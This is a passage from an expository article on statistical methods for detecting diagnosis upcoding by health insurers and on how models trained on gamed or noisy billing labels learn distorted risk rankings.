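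We can rank the plans correctly by asking what each would have reported for the other's members. Plan 1 would have reported the disease in 17 percent of Plan 2's members, compared with the 13.7 percent that Plan 2 reported. Plan 2 would have reported it in 6.7 percent of Plan 1's members, compared with the 10 percent that Plan 1 reported. Plan 1 therefore codes more heavily in both populations. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the insurer that would report more for the same patients always has the lower λ, so insurers can be ranked without knowing λ or the true disease rate.

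A patient has only one insurer at a time, so researchers have to estimate how another would have coded the same patient. They usually train a model to predict the code from the patient's characteristics and the insurer's identity. They then run each patient through the model twice, changing only the insurer, and average the difference. Doing this for every pair of insurers produces the ranking. The estimates can be fairly rough, because only the sign of each difference affects the order.

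### How well does the ranking work?

Chang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They created 20 insurers with different values of λ and 500 patients each, and ran the simulation ten times at each of 11 levels of difference between the insurers' patients. They scored each ranking by the share of the five worst insurers that an auditor would find by working down it.

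When patients differed greatly between insurers, seven audits guided by the best causal method found an average of 4.3 of the five worst offenders (86%). This method reweighted the data to make the insurers' patients more comparable. Outlier detection found an average of 2.6 (52%), and choosing seven insurers at random would find an average of 1.75 (35%).

The advantage depended on how much patients differed between insurers. Chang and colleagues also averaged performance over all possible numbers of audits. On this measure, when every insurer had similar patients, the same causal method scored 0.614 and outlier detection scored 0.648, a difference well within the variation between runs. Another causal method, DragonNet, scored 0.755, so causal methods as a group still led. When patients differed most between insurers, a ranking by reported rates scored 0.299, well below the 0.473 for a random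 order. The insurers most willing to game had the healthiest patients in these data, so their reported rates looked unremarkable.

The method can therefore work when its assumptions hold, as they did in the simulation, which included every patient characteristic that affected the diagnosis. A test on real records was much less convincing. Data from private insurers are hard to get, so Chang and colleagues used claims from 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and treated each US state as if it were an insurer. They ranked the states by how readily doctors recorded uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, given patients' characteristics and diagnoses the year before, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics on each state's health care.

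The five strongest positive correlations were weak, though four of them involved for-profit providers, as one would expect if profit drives coding. The highest was 0.294, with the share of for-profit providers of outpatient physical and speech therapy (p = 0.036). The ratio of for-profit to nonprofit hospitals came next at 0.272 (p = 0.053), and the other three had p-values above 0.10. With 104 statistics, chance alone could easily produce a highest correlation of about 0.294. The incentive the method is meant to detect is also mostly absent from traditional Medicare.

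### Why outlier detection fails

Outlier detection, the traditional tool for finding fraud, learns what ordinary records look like and flags those that differ. It works well for stolen credit cards because the thief buys things the owner never did. A false diagnosis is usually harder to spot because an insurer has good reason to add it where it seems plausible. Heart failure on the record of an 80-year-old with diabetes and swollen ankles looks ordinary. And if many insurers add the same code to the same kind of patient, the false records become part of what the algorithm learns as normal.

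Zapzalka and colleagues tested an outlier detector in two settings. They trained it on records they took to be honest, then used it to estimate the share of false records in another set. In a simulation of loan applicants who lied about having a job, the estimate stayed about the same whether the true share was zero or 20 percent. On Medicare records, the estimate was about the same for every diagnosis and every insurer.

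Outlier scores can still show differences between groups. *Applications of Machine Learning to the Identification of Anomalous ER Claims* (Crawford and Petela, 2022) compares the severity level on each of 9,793 emergency-room claims with the levels on claims for similar diagnoses. A claim's score is the share of comparable claims with a severity at least as high, so a low score is suspicious. Hospital claims averaged 0.79, and claims from free-standing emergency rooms averaged 0.66. The difference is far too large to be chance, but free-standing emergency rooms could have seen sicker patients with the same diagnoses.

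Crawford and Petela did better when they trained a model on another 20,086 claims whose amounts human reviewers had already checked and corrected. The model predicted how much a review would save. Reviewing the 10 percent of claims it ranked highest would have saved $21.6 million, compared with $15.4 million from reviewing those with the largest bills. The corrections may also be biased, since an insurer saves money whenever a review lowers a bill, although some of these reviews raised the payment.

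### Using deaths to estimate how many codes are false

Zapzalka and colleagues look for evidence in what happens to patients after a diagnosis code is recorded. Heart failure raises a patient's risk of death, but a false heart failure code does not. If an insurer adds the code to healthy people, its members with the code will die at a lower rate than expected for people with heart failure. The size of the difference indicates how many of the codes are false.

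For example, suppose that people with a certain disease have a 25 percent chance of dying within the year, and similar people without it have a 5 percent chance. An insurer reports the disease for 100 members, but only 80 have it. About 20 of those 80 will die, along with about one of the other 20, so the death rate in the coded group is about 21 percent. That is 16 points above the rate for members without the code. If all 100 had the disease, the difference would be 20 points. It is a fifth smaller because a fifth of the codes are false.

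The general formula for the misreporting rate, the share of an insurer's codes that are false, is

misreporting rate = (τ′ − τ) / δ′

- τ is the difference in death rates between the insurer's members who have the code and similar members who don't.
- τ′ is how large this difference should be if every code were true. Researchers estimate the effect of the disease in traditional Medicare, for each kind of patient, and average it over the insurer's members with the code.
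- δ′ is the same estimated effect of the disease, averaged over the insurer's members without the code.

In the example, τ is 16 points and both τ′ and δ′ are 20. In practice τ′ and δ′ can differ because a disease may be deadlier for some patients than for others, and members with the code are typically older. The formula divides by δ′ because people with false codes don't have the disease. Zapzalka and colleagues assume people with false codes are a random sample of everyone without the disease, and the insurer's members without the code represent that group.

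The misreporting rate is different from the false-report rate, α, which is the chance that a member without the disease gets the code. Suppose that 2 percent of members have a code for malnutrition and 16.5 percent of those codes are false. Then only about 0.3 percent of members without malnutrition have the code. An insurer can look quite dishonest by its misreporting rate even when its false-report rate is close to zero, particularly for a rare disease.

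### What the Medicare test found

Zapzalka and colleagues applied the formula to records from 2018 and 2019, with death during 2019 as the outcome. They estimated the effects of each disease from 868,255 people who stayed in traditional Medicare. The private-plan group was 166,539 people who had traditional Medicare throughout 2018 and moved to a private plan in 2019. A fair comparison has to adjust for earlier illness, which Medicare records mostly as diagnosis codes. This group's earlier codes came from traditional Medicare, so no private insurer had influenced them.

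Nobody knew the true number of false codes, so Zapzalka and colleagues checked their results using diagnoses that don't raise a plan's payment. An insurer gains nothing by inventing these, so a sound method should put their misreporting rate near zero. They kept only diagnoses that at least 1 percent of the switchers had and that raised the chance of death by more than 10 percentage points, since the estimates become very imprecise when a disease has little effect on the outcome.

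| Diagnosis | Raises payment? | Estimated share false | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium and encephalopathy | No | −1.1% | −10.1 to 6.4% |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −1.8% | −7.4 to 1.2% |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukemia | Yes | 14.8% | 3.2 to 24.8% |
| Protein-calorie malnutrition | Yes | 16.5% | 5.4 to 24.1% |
| Heart or lung failure and shock | Yes | 4.4% | 1.4 to 14.6% |
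| Artificial openings for feeding or elimination | Yes | −1.7% | −10.9 to 16.9% |
| Sepsis and shock | Yes | 14.7% | −0.6 to 19.2% |
| Acute kidney failure | Yes | 2.7% | −3.1 to 13.3% |
| Paralysis of one side of the body | Yes | 21.4% | 2.6 to 31.1% |
| Heart attack | Yes | 8.7% | −3.9 to 19.8% |

The estimates for both non-payment diagnoses were close to zero. The estimates for metastatic cancer and malnutrition, the two payment categories with the strongest effect on death, were around 15 percent and significantly above zero. But only four of the eight payment categories were significantly above zero, and most of the intervals are wide.

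A simple comparison of coding rates would have suggested the opposite. After adjusting for the same characteristics, Zapzalka and colleagues found that private plans reported the four diagnoses they examined most closely less often than traditional Medicare did. If a plan's members are healthier, it can report fewer codes than expected and some can still be false. Comparing deaths without adjusting for patients' characteristics was also misleading, because it suggested a lot of misreporting even for the diagnoses that earn nothing.

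Zapzalka and colleagues also estimated misreporting for each of the four largest insurers and for all the smaller ones combined, which they treated as a fifth. Two of the five had rates significantly above zero for metastatic cancer, and none did for delirium. The cancer result isn't good evidence that the other three insurers were honest, because the samples were small. Only 2,646 switchers had a cancer code, and just a fifth of the private-plan data went into the final calculation, which leaves roughly 500 patients divided among five insurers.

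### When would a true code look false?

The formula works only if a disease is equally deadly in private plans and in traditional Medicare for people with the same recorded characteristics. More thorough coding could easily violate this assumption. In the earlier example, suppose that all 100 coded members have the disease, but 40 have a mild form that the insurer found by searching, with a 15 percent chance of death. Fifteen of the 60 members with severe disease and six of the 40 with mild disease will die, for a total of 21 deaths, as before. The formula would again give a false-code rate of 20 percent, although every code is true. Good care would have the same effect if it lowered the death rate among members with the disease from 25 to 21 percent.

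Coding intensity in private plans is highest for conditions with many mild cases, such as obesity and moderate kidney disease. The method is therefore least reliable for the diagnoses where it matters most whether extra codes are false or reflect more complete coding. Zapzalka and colleagues mostly tested acute or severe conditions, which reduces the problem but leaves obesity and the other heavily coded conditions unexamined.

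Other violations would hide false codes. An insurer is more likely to add a false malnutrition code to the record of someone frail and thin than to that of a randomly chosen healthy member. If the 20 members with false codes in the example had a 15 percent chance of dying instead of 5, the estimate would fall from 20 percent to 10. Missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare would also lower the estimate. If 5 percent of the patients without the code there actually had the disease, its apparent effect on the risk of death would shrink from 20 percentage points to 19, and the estimate would fall to about 16 percent.

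The most doubtful assumption is that no unmeasured factor confounds the comparison. Zapzalka and colleagues adjust for age, sex, race and the previous year's payment categories, but not for frailty, income or how advanced a cancer is. A hidden factor that strengthens the link between disease and death equally in both programs cancels out, because it raises τ, τ′ and δ′ by the same proportion, but one that differs between the programs biases the result. For instance, people being treated for cancer might avoid changing plans for fear of losing access to their hospital. Those who did switch would then tend to have less advanced disease, so fewer of them would die and their accurate cancer codes would look false.

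The estimate that 14.8 percent of cancer diagnoses are false corresponds to a shortfall of about 4 percentage points in the effect on death. For malnutrition, the shortfall is about 4.5 points. An unrecorded difference in health of that size would account for the whole result. Such a difference seems quite possible for cancer, because doctors usually confirm metastatic cancer and acute leukemia with scans or laboratory tests, and it would be surprising if one in seven of these diagnoses were invented.

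The diagnoses that don't affect payment help rule out explanations that apply to all switchers. If everyone who switched were healthier than their records suggested, delirium codes would look false too, and they don't. The same reasoning applies to survival before switching. Someone who joined a private plan in June must have survived until June, which lowers deaths among switchers whatever their diagnosis. But the check can't detect a hidden difference that affects only cancer patients. It also relies on two diagnoses, and the interval for one of them extends to 6.4 percent.

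Unmeasured confounding is a more serious problem for the ranking by λ. That method uses no data on what happened to patients later, so it counts any unrecorded difference in health as gaming. An honest insurer with unusually frail members would rank among the worst offenders. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they attribute all remaining differences between insurers to gaming, so an insurer that finds more true cases also gets a lower λ. They also assume that patients' characteristics are recorded truthfully. An insurer that inflated every diagnosis would appear to have very sick members, and adjusting for their apparent sickness would hide part of the inflation. Studying people who have just switched avoids this problem but leaves out long-standing members, whose records an insurer has had years to search.

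The ranking is thus best thought of as a measure of coding intensity among similar patients, which is still useful for deciding which charts to open first. Both research teams warn that their methods could lead to unfair accusations against organizations that can do little to defend themselves. Chang and colleagues recommend a trial period in which auditors see the rankings but don't act on them.

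### Tracking when new codes appear

Enache and Rose study how quickly insurers add new diagnoses, which an annual count doesn't measure because it treats January and December codes alike. They plot the share of members who have received a new code by each date and measure the area under the curve. If 12 percent of a plan's members get a code at the end of March and nobody gets it later, the area for the year is 12 percent of nine months, or about 1.1 months per member. If the same 12 percent get it at the end of September, the area is about 0.4 months. Comparing the areas for private plans and traditional Medicare shows where private plans add codes sooner or more often, which could give early warning after a change in the payment formula.

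A related measure is used to detect exaggerated severity. Medicare pays for only one level of dementia at a time, and it pays the most for severe dementia. The measure takes the gap between new codes for severe and mild dementia in private plans and subtracts the same gap in traditional Medicare. A positive result suggests that insurers may be reporting mild cases as severe. Enache and Rose call this "possible" upcoding, since a plan could also have more members with severe dementia.

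Enache and Rose tested the measures on simulated data, with a million people in each program and 1,000 repetitions. They started with a national survey in which older adults reported their own health conditions, with no billing incentive. They then added false codes for heart arrhythmia and severe dementia, at rates of 20 to 30 percent in the private program and 5 percent in traditional Medicare. They also deleted up to 15 percent of all diagnoses from traditional Medicare.

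For arrhythmia, the difference in areas grew with the number of false codes and changed little when diagnoses were missing from traditional Medicare. A ratio of average diagnosis counts, similar to MedPAC's ratio of risk scores, barely responded to false codes in two of 115 categories, but rose when traditional Medicare lost diagnoses, even though private coding was the same. An overall ratio is therefore a poor way to find a problem with one diagnosis, though this doesn't undermine MedPAC's measure as an estimate of total coding intensity.

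Enache and Rose also offer a correction for missing diagnoses, based on how often chronic illnesses disappear from patients' records. If 10 percent of people with such an illness lack the code a year later, the correction adds 10 percentage points to the curve for traditional Medicare. This looks crude, because the 10 percent refers to people already diagnosed, while the curve describes all members. For a disease that few people develop in a year, the correction could be larger than the quantity being corrected. The measures also do not yet adjust for differences in health between the two groups, so they are open to the same objection as a simple comparison of coding rates.

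Enache and Rose had to simulate their data because researchers have no individual records that mark which diagnoses are upcoded. Auditors do review individual codes, but they judge only whether the chart supports the diagnosis, and researchers usually have just the claims. Enache and Rose have released software that generates artificial patients with every false code marked, so other teams can compare detection methods on the same patients. These comparisons can show which methods find false codes inserted by a known rule, but insurers may choose their false codes by rules that nobody has simulated.

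## What does a model learn from labels that were gamed?

If we know how often each kind of error occurs, we can work out what a model will learn from the codes, even if we don't know which ones are false.

Consider patients who share the same recorded features x, such as age, other diagnoses and insurer. Let η(x) be the share of them who truly have heart failure, and suppose for now that every real case gets the label. Some healthy patients get it too, at the false-report rate α(x). The share of patients with the label is then

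reported rate = η(x) + (1 − η(x)) × α(x)

A well-fitted model learns this reported rate. Most classifiers train by minimizing a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the recorded label. If 216 of 1,000 similar patients have the label, the total penalty is lowest when the model predicts 21.6 percent for each of them, no matter how many of the 216 are ill. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that under any penalty that rewards accurate probabilities, a model trained on noisy labels approaches the probability of the noisy label instead of the probability of the true label.

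Real records also miss cases. If a patient with the disease goes unlabeled at rate β(x), the formula becomes

reported rate = (1 − β(x)) × η(x) + α(x) × (1 − η(x))

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive this formula and turn it around to recover the true risk:

η(x) = (reported rate − α(x)) / (1 − α(x) − β(x))

The recovery works only if α(x) and β(x) add up to less than 1. When they add up to 1, sick and healthy patients are equally likely to get the label, so it carries no information. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) imposes the same condition and stresses that it has to hold for every kind of case, not just on average.

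### When do false reports change the ranking?

If α is the same for everyone, predictions are too high but stay in the right order. With α at 5 percent and no missed cases, a true risk of zero becomes 5 percent, 10 percent becomes 14.5, and 20 percent becomes 24. Predictions rise most for the healthiest patients, because more of them lack the condition and so can be falsely labeled as having it. A clinic that calls its hundred riskiest patients would still call the right people, but one that calls everyone above a fixed cutoff would call too many.

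The order can change once α differs between insurers:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 10% |
| Insurer's false-report rate | 2% | 15% |
| Real cases per 1,000 similar patients | 200 | 100 |
| False labels per 1,000 similar patients | 16 | 135 |
| Risk the model learns | 21.6% | 23.5% |

Patient B has half of Patient A's risk but gets the higher prediction. This would happen at any false-report rate above about 12.9 percent for B's insurer. A clinic that calls patients with predictions above 22 percent would call B but not A.

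These rates are invented, and 15 percent is high. The malnutrition estimate in the previous section implied that only about 0.3 percent of members without the condition had a false code. At that rate, only patients whose risks were already close would change places. But it would also quadruple the predicted risk of someone whose true risk is 0.1 percent, so even a low rate matters for rare diseases.

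Missed cases can lead a model to rank the healthier of two patients as sicker, even when every recorded code is true. Suppose a patient in traditional Medicare has a true risk of 20 percent, and doctors there fail to record 30 percent of cases. The model learns a risk of 14 percent. A member of a private plan has a true risk of 16 percent, but the plan searches its charts and misses only 5 percent of cases, so the model learns 15.2 percent. For someone who wants to know which patient is sicker, this error is as misleading as one caused by upcoding.

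Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, build an example of this kind from survey data on diabetes. They assume that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. A model trained on diagnoses then underestimates uninsured people's risk, which would make them less likely to be sent for the test that could correct a missed diagnosis.

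The total number of errors matters less than where they fall. Menon and colleagues prove that even unequal error rates preserve the ranking if, roughly, the rates depend only on the true risk and are highest for the most ambiguous cases, and the excess of missed cases over false reports does not grow with the risk. Honest annotators may come close to meeting these conditions, since they mostly make mistakes on hard examples. In one test, Menon and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, concentrating the errors on digits that were hard to tell apart. Ordinary regression still classified 94.5 percent of new digits correctly.

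In the example of patients A and B, with equal numbers of each, fewer than 8 percent of labels are wrong, yet the ranking is reversed. The conditions of the proof don't hold here because the errors depend on who pays for the patient's care.

### Why don't more data or a test set reveal the problem?

More data makes the wrong ranking of A and B more likely. With 100 records for each kind of patient, a model that simply counts labels would rank B above A about 63 percent of the time. With 1,000 records of each kind, that rises to about 85 percent, and with 10,000 it would happen almost always. If the labels were true, 100 records of each kind would give the correct order about 98 percent of the time.

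Mikhaeil and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. When the labeling error is correlated with a feature, the estimated coefficients stay wrong no matter how large the sample is, and the prediction errors are correlated with the same feature.

A test set labeled in the same way makes matters worse, because it favors the wrong model. Suppose that a developer compares a model trained on the gamed labels with one that somehow predicts the true risks. The table shows the average squared difference between prediction and label, where lower is better, for a test set with equal numbers of patients like A and B:

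| Model | Predictions for A and B | Error on reported labels | Error on true condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on gamed labels | 21.6%, 23.5% | 0.175 | 0.134 |
| Predicts the true risk | 20%, 10% | 0.184 | 0.125 |

The developer can see only the third column and would choose the first model. Checking each insurer separately wouldn't change this choice, because the first model's predictions match the reported rate exactly at both insurers. It therefore passes a standard test of whether a model is equally well calibrated across groups.

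Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, study this problem in simulations and synthetic insurance data. A common remedy for unequal performance is to give the model each patient's group or fit a separate model for each group. This improves the fit to the reported label in every group, but they warn that if the label is biased between groups, the better fit can introduce a disparity with respect to the true condition.

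Gamed labels can also distort comparisons between people and algorithms. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that doctors try to judge the disease while a model predicts a label, and that researchers often score both against the label. If a patient's record contained a false heart failure code, a doctor who correctly judged the heart healthy would be marked wrong.

### What happens if the developer removes the insurer's name?

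The reversal depends on the model having the patient's insurer as an input, so a developer might delete that field. The predictions for each kind of patient then reflect the average false-report rate across insurers, weighted by how likely such patients are to belong to each one. If A and B are each equally likely to belong to either insurer, this average is 8.5 percent for both. The model then predicts 26.8 percent for A and 17.7 percent for B, which are both too high but in the right order again.

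This only works fully if the remaining features don't help predict the insurer. Suppose the heavy coder covers 80 percent of patients in one ZIP code and 20 percent in another. A person with a true risk of 10 percent would get a prediction of 21.2 percent in the first ZIP code and 14.1 percent in the second. Patients A and B might still be ranked correctly, but many pairs with closer risks would not.

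Models can pick up such clues from unlikely places. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports a model that predicted a patient's type of insurance from the X-ray alone, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model concentrated on joints and the edges of bones, so it may have been estimating the patient's age. Distinguishing two Medicare insurers with members of similar age would be harder from an X-ray. But claims records offer more direct clues, including the hospital, the county, a home visit for a health assessment and the number of recorded diagnoses.

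Restricting a model to a few understandable features may help. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) tested this on university admissions after researchers added a known bias to the labels. When the bias concerned gender or race, models that used opaque numerical summaries of the applications reproduced it, while models that used scores on a written rubric did not. The rubric scores gave only partial protection when the bias instead favored features associated with being male. The rubric might measure some of those features for good reason, and a model can't separate their legitimate value from the bias. The count of a patient's diagnoses has the same problem because it reflects both illness and the insurer's effort to record them.

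Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) argue in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that a developer should exclude a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is correlated with the reported label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. A patient's insurer would meet this test if its members were slightly healthier than similar patients elsewhere but received more diagnoses. To apply the rule, a developer must know at least the direction of the feature's correlation with the true outcome, and a file of reported labels doesn't contain that information.

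### Can standard corrections for label noise help?

The many machine-learning methods for training on wrong, or "noisy," labels differ in what they assume about the errors. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines the usual categories. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends only on the true class, so all healthy patients are equally likely to be mislabeled. Under instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the individual case, as when insurers code differently.

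If a developer knows α and β for each kind of patient, the inverse formula recovers the true risk. For patient B, it gives (23.5 − 15) / 0.85, or 10 percent. If the developer knows only the average false-report rate of 8.5 percent and applies it to everyone, the corrected risks are 14.3 percent for A and 16.4 percent for B, still in the wrong order. No correction that uses the same two error rates for all patients can fix the ranking, because it shifts and rescales every prediction in the same way.

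**Transition matrices.** With more than two classes, the error rates form a table called a noise-transition matrix. Each entry is the probability that a case of one true class receives a particular label. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes two ways of using it. Forward correction passes the model's prediction through the matrix before comparing it with the label. For patient B, a candidate prediction of 10 percent becomes an expected label rate of 23.5 percent, which matches the records, so training does not push the prediction higher. Backward correction reweights the penalty using the inverse of the matrix, which often makes training less stable. In experiments, the corrected models came within a few percentage points of models trained on clean labels, while uncorrected models could lose 40 points or more. The framework addressed class-conditional errors,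 and it remained an open question whether it could handle instance-dependent noise.

Many methods estimate the matrix from anchor points, which are cases whose true class is practically certain. If 3 percent of clearly healthy patients have a heart failure code, the estimate of α is 3 percent. This fails when insurers choose where to add codes. An insurer is more likely to add a false heart failure code to the record of a breathless 80-year-old than to that of a 66-year-old marathon runner. An estimate from clearly healthy patients would be far too low for the patients whose records insurers are most likely to inflate.

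Recent work has improved the estimates without removing this assumption. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (September 2026) introduces a new estimator for the class-conditional model, which it says has worked well in practice even where errors vary between cases. That may be true of ordinary mistakes, but the example of patients A and B shows why that success is a poor guide to errors that depend on payment. Letting the matrix vary is much harder because a problem with K classes then involves K² unknown functions of the features instead of K² unknown numbers, as *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains.

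One label per case generally isn't enough to determine these functions. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which 70 percent of similar cases are labeled positive. That rate would result if every case were truly positive and 30 percent were wrongly labeled negative. It would also result if 70 percent were truly positive, with 10 percent of those labeled negative and 23.3 percent of the true negatives labeled positive.

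Liu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, three independent labels per case are needed to work out how often each labeler errs, and that three are enough. The error rates are estimated from the pattern of agreement among the three labelers. This works even if all the labelers are biased in the same direction, as long as their errors are independent among patients with the same features and true condition. Insurance codes are unlikely to meet this requirement. If an insurer suggests heart failure to three doctors and all three accept, their labels agree perfectly, and the estimated error rate would be zero.

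Forward correction can fail even with the exact matrix. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave it that matrix and trained image classifiers on two standard collections of small photographs. Accuracy rose at first, then fell until the corrected models were no better than uncorrected ones.

The cause was memorization. A large network can fit each training example separately, and it fits a patient with a heart failure code best by predicting heart failure with certainty, even when α is 15 percent. The correction relies on averaging over many similar patients, which a network that memorizes individuals no longer does. Stopping training early preserves some of the correction's benefit. A simple regression fitted to millions of claims has little capacity to memorize, so it should be less vulnerable than the networks in these experiments.

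**Robust losses.** Another approach changes the training penalty so that wrong labels have less influence, without estimating error rates. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) study penalties that add up to a constant over all possible labels, such as the absolute difference between prediction and label. They prove that with two classes and such a penalty, symmetric noise affecting fewer than half the labels leaves the best classifier unchanged. For class-conditional noise, their proof also requires that a perfect classifier exist, which is rarely true in medicine. Menon and colleagues drop this requirement for flexible models and allow error rates to vary between patients, but only if α(x) equals β(x). Upcoding raises α but not β. A patient with a true risk of 45 percent and a false-report rate of 15 percent has a reported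 rate of 53 percent, so a model trained with a robust loss would classify this patient as ill.

These losses also discard information that a hospital or insurer usually wants. With the absolute difference as the penalty, the best prediction is 0 whenever fewer than half of similar patients have the label. Patients A and B would both get 0, so the predictions would not show who needs care first. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) presents newer designs and notes that the guarantees for existing families of losses hold when clean labels dominate. Clean labels dominate for patients like B, since 86.5 percent of their labels are correct, but more than half of their positive labels are false.

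Feng and colleagues note that filtering out suspicious examples often works better in practice than matrix corrections. A common filter keeps the examples that the model fits easily, on the theory that wrong labels are harder to fit. As with outlier detection, plausible false codes would tend to pass. The filter might even discard the honest records of patients whom the insurer had overlooked.

Mikhaeil and colleagues use a measurement model, which treats the true condition as unknown and specifies how the label depends on it. Their diabetes model uses public health research to set how much sicker an uninsured person must be to get a diagnosis. It assumes that nobody has a false diagnosis, and that assumption would have to change for upcoding. The data can't determine all of the model's parameters, so the results depend on how accurate the outside knowledge is. Where that knowledge is weak,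 researchers can vary the assumptions and see how much the predictions change. To model gamed codes, they would also need each insurer's false-report rate, which the methods in the previous section can so far estimate only roughly, and only for some diseases.

Any of these methods could do well on benchmarks and still fail on labels that someone was paid to change. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) explains that researchers usually create instance-dependent errors by combining an image's features at random to decide which labels to flip. The benchmark adds a version based on a model's own uncertainty. Neither rule takes into account who pays for a label or how much.

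Error rates may also change once a correction is in use. If Medicare reduced payments using an estimated α for each insurer, insurers would have a reason to change their coding, and last year's estimate might no longer apply. A researcher's private model won't change how insurers code.

### How do gamed labels differ from gamed inputs?

A large literature on strategic classification covers people who change the information a model receives in order to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game in which a decision-maker learns from correctly labeled examples and publishes a rule. Applicants see the rule and may alter their features, at a cost. The decision-maker wants to classify them by their original features.

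Their example is a school that admits students partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success. Suppose the right rule would admit families with more than 100 books, and admission is worth the price of 100 books to any family. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, families with 30 books will buy 70 more. If it publishes a cutoff of 200, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worth reaching. The school then admits exactly the students it wanted, although some of their families have to buy books only to qualify.

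The school can do this because it learned from true labels that 100 is the right number. If the labels were gamed, for example because teachers earned bonuses for reporting success, the school would start from the wrong rule and wouldn't know how to adjust its cutoff.

Hardt and colleagues proved that strategic classification is computationally intractable in general, even with true labels, though they found efficient methods for some kinds of manipulation cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this by showing that, if a standard conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm can always find even a rule that no small change would improve.

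A diagnosis code can be a model's input or its label. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an input to Medicare's payment formula. The paper assumes that the decision-maker has data from before the manipulation began, or from a program without the incentive, and that upcoding leaves the true outcome unchanged. When the same code is the label for heart failure, upcoding alters the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. The paper's methods, which choose features and shrink their weights, don't address that problem.

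### What if the model influences later labels?

Insurers would upcode even if no researcher trained a model on the codes, but some models change the data that appear after their release. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to borrowers it considers risky. The higher payments make them more likely to default, so the prediction helps make itself true. No one is being dishonest, and the defaults are real. The paper's framework includes strategic classification as a special case, since people who respond to a published rule also change the data.

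Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the resulting cycle, in which each new model changes the data again and soon needs replacing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the cycle settles if the loss function is suitably curved and the data change only slightly when the model changes. The model is then stable, meaning that retraining on the data it helped to produce returns the same model.

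The cycle could combine with gamed labels if an insurer used a model to decide which charts to search for more diagnoses. Suppose that 10 percent of a group of patients have a condition and 5 percent of the rest are falsely reported to have it, so the first model predicts 14.5 percent. Suppose also that reviewers search harder where the prediction is higher, so that each year the false-report rate is half of the latest prediction. Retraining raises the prediction to 16.5 percent, then 17.4 and 17.8, and it settles at about 18.2 percent. At that point the prediction matches the rate of positive labels exactly, but 45 percent of those positive labels are false.

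## What have health models trained on billing data learned?

In the best-documented cases of health models learning the wrong thing, the models learned who gets medical care, because an illness enters the records only after a patient reaches a doctor who recognizes it. Nobody had changed a label for money in these cases. There is much less evidence on how upcoding affects clinical models.

### Predicting strokes from medical records

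In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) used patients' records to predict strokes. Some of the statistically significant predictors, including colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, had no obvious connection with the brain. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* interprets these predictors as signs that a patient uses a lot of health care.

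This makes sense because a stroke gets into the records only if the patient notices the symptoms and goes to a hospital, and a doctor there makes the right diagnosis. Someone who gets screened for cancer or sees a doctor about blocked sinuses is probably also more likely to go to the hospital about a numb arm.

Suppose that 1,000 people see doctors regularly and 1,000 rarely do, and that 20 people in each group have a minor stroke. Doctors diagnose 18 of the strokes in the first group and 12 in the second. If 600 of the regular visitors and 200 of the others have had a colon screening, then about 1.65 percent of screened people will have a stroke code, compared with 1.4 percent of unscreened people. A model trained on these codes would associate screening with an 18 percent higher risk of stroke, although the true risk is 2 percent for everyone.

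The distortion here comes from access to care, patients' willingness to seek it and doctors' mistakes. "Moral hazard" in the paper's title is the economists' term for people using more care when insurance pays for it. Money therefore affects the labels by changing how patients behave, not what the labeler writes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that algorithms trained on such data can magnify existing errors in human judgment. But a predictor can be statistically significant without mattering much, so we can't tell from the odd predictors alone how many patients the model would rank wrongly.

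### Spending as a label for medical need

The best-known case is an algorithm that a health system used to choose patients for a program offering extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined about 100,000 of its yearly risk scores, and Autor (2025) reproduces their study in the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*. The program automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent and referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

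The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar spending. At the median score, it was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

At any given score, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients. They also had worse laboratory results and higher blood pressure, with systolic readings 5.7 points higher. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

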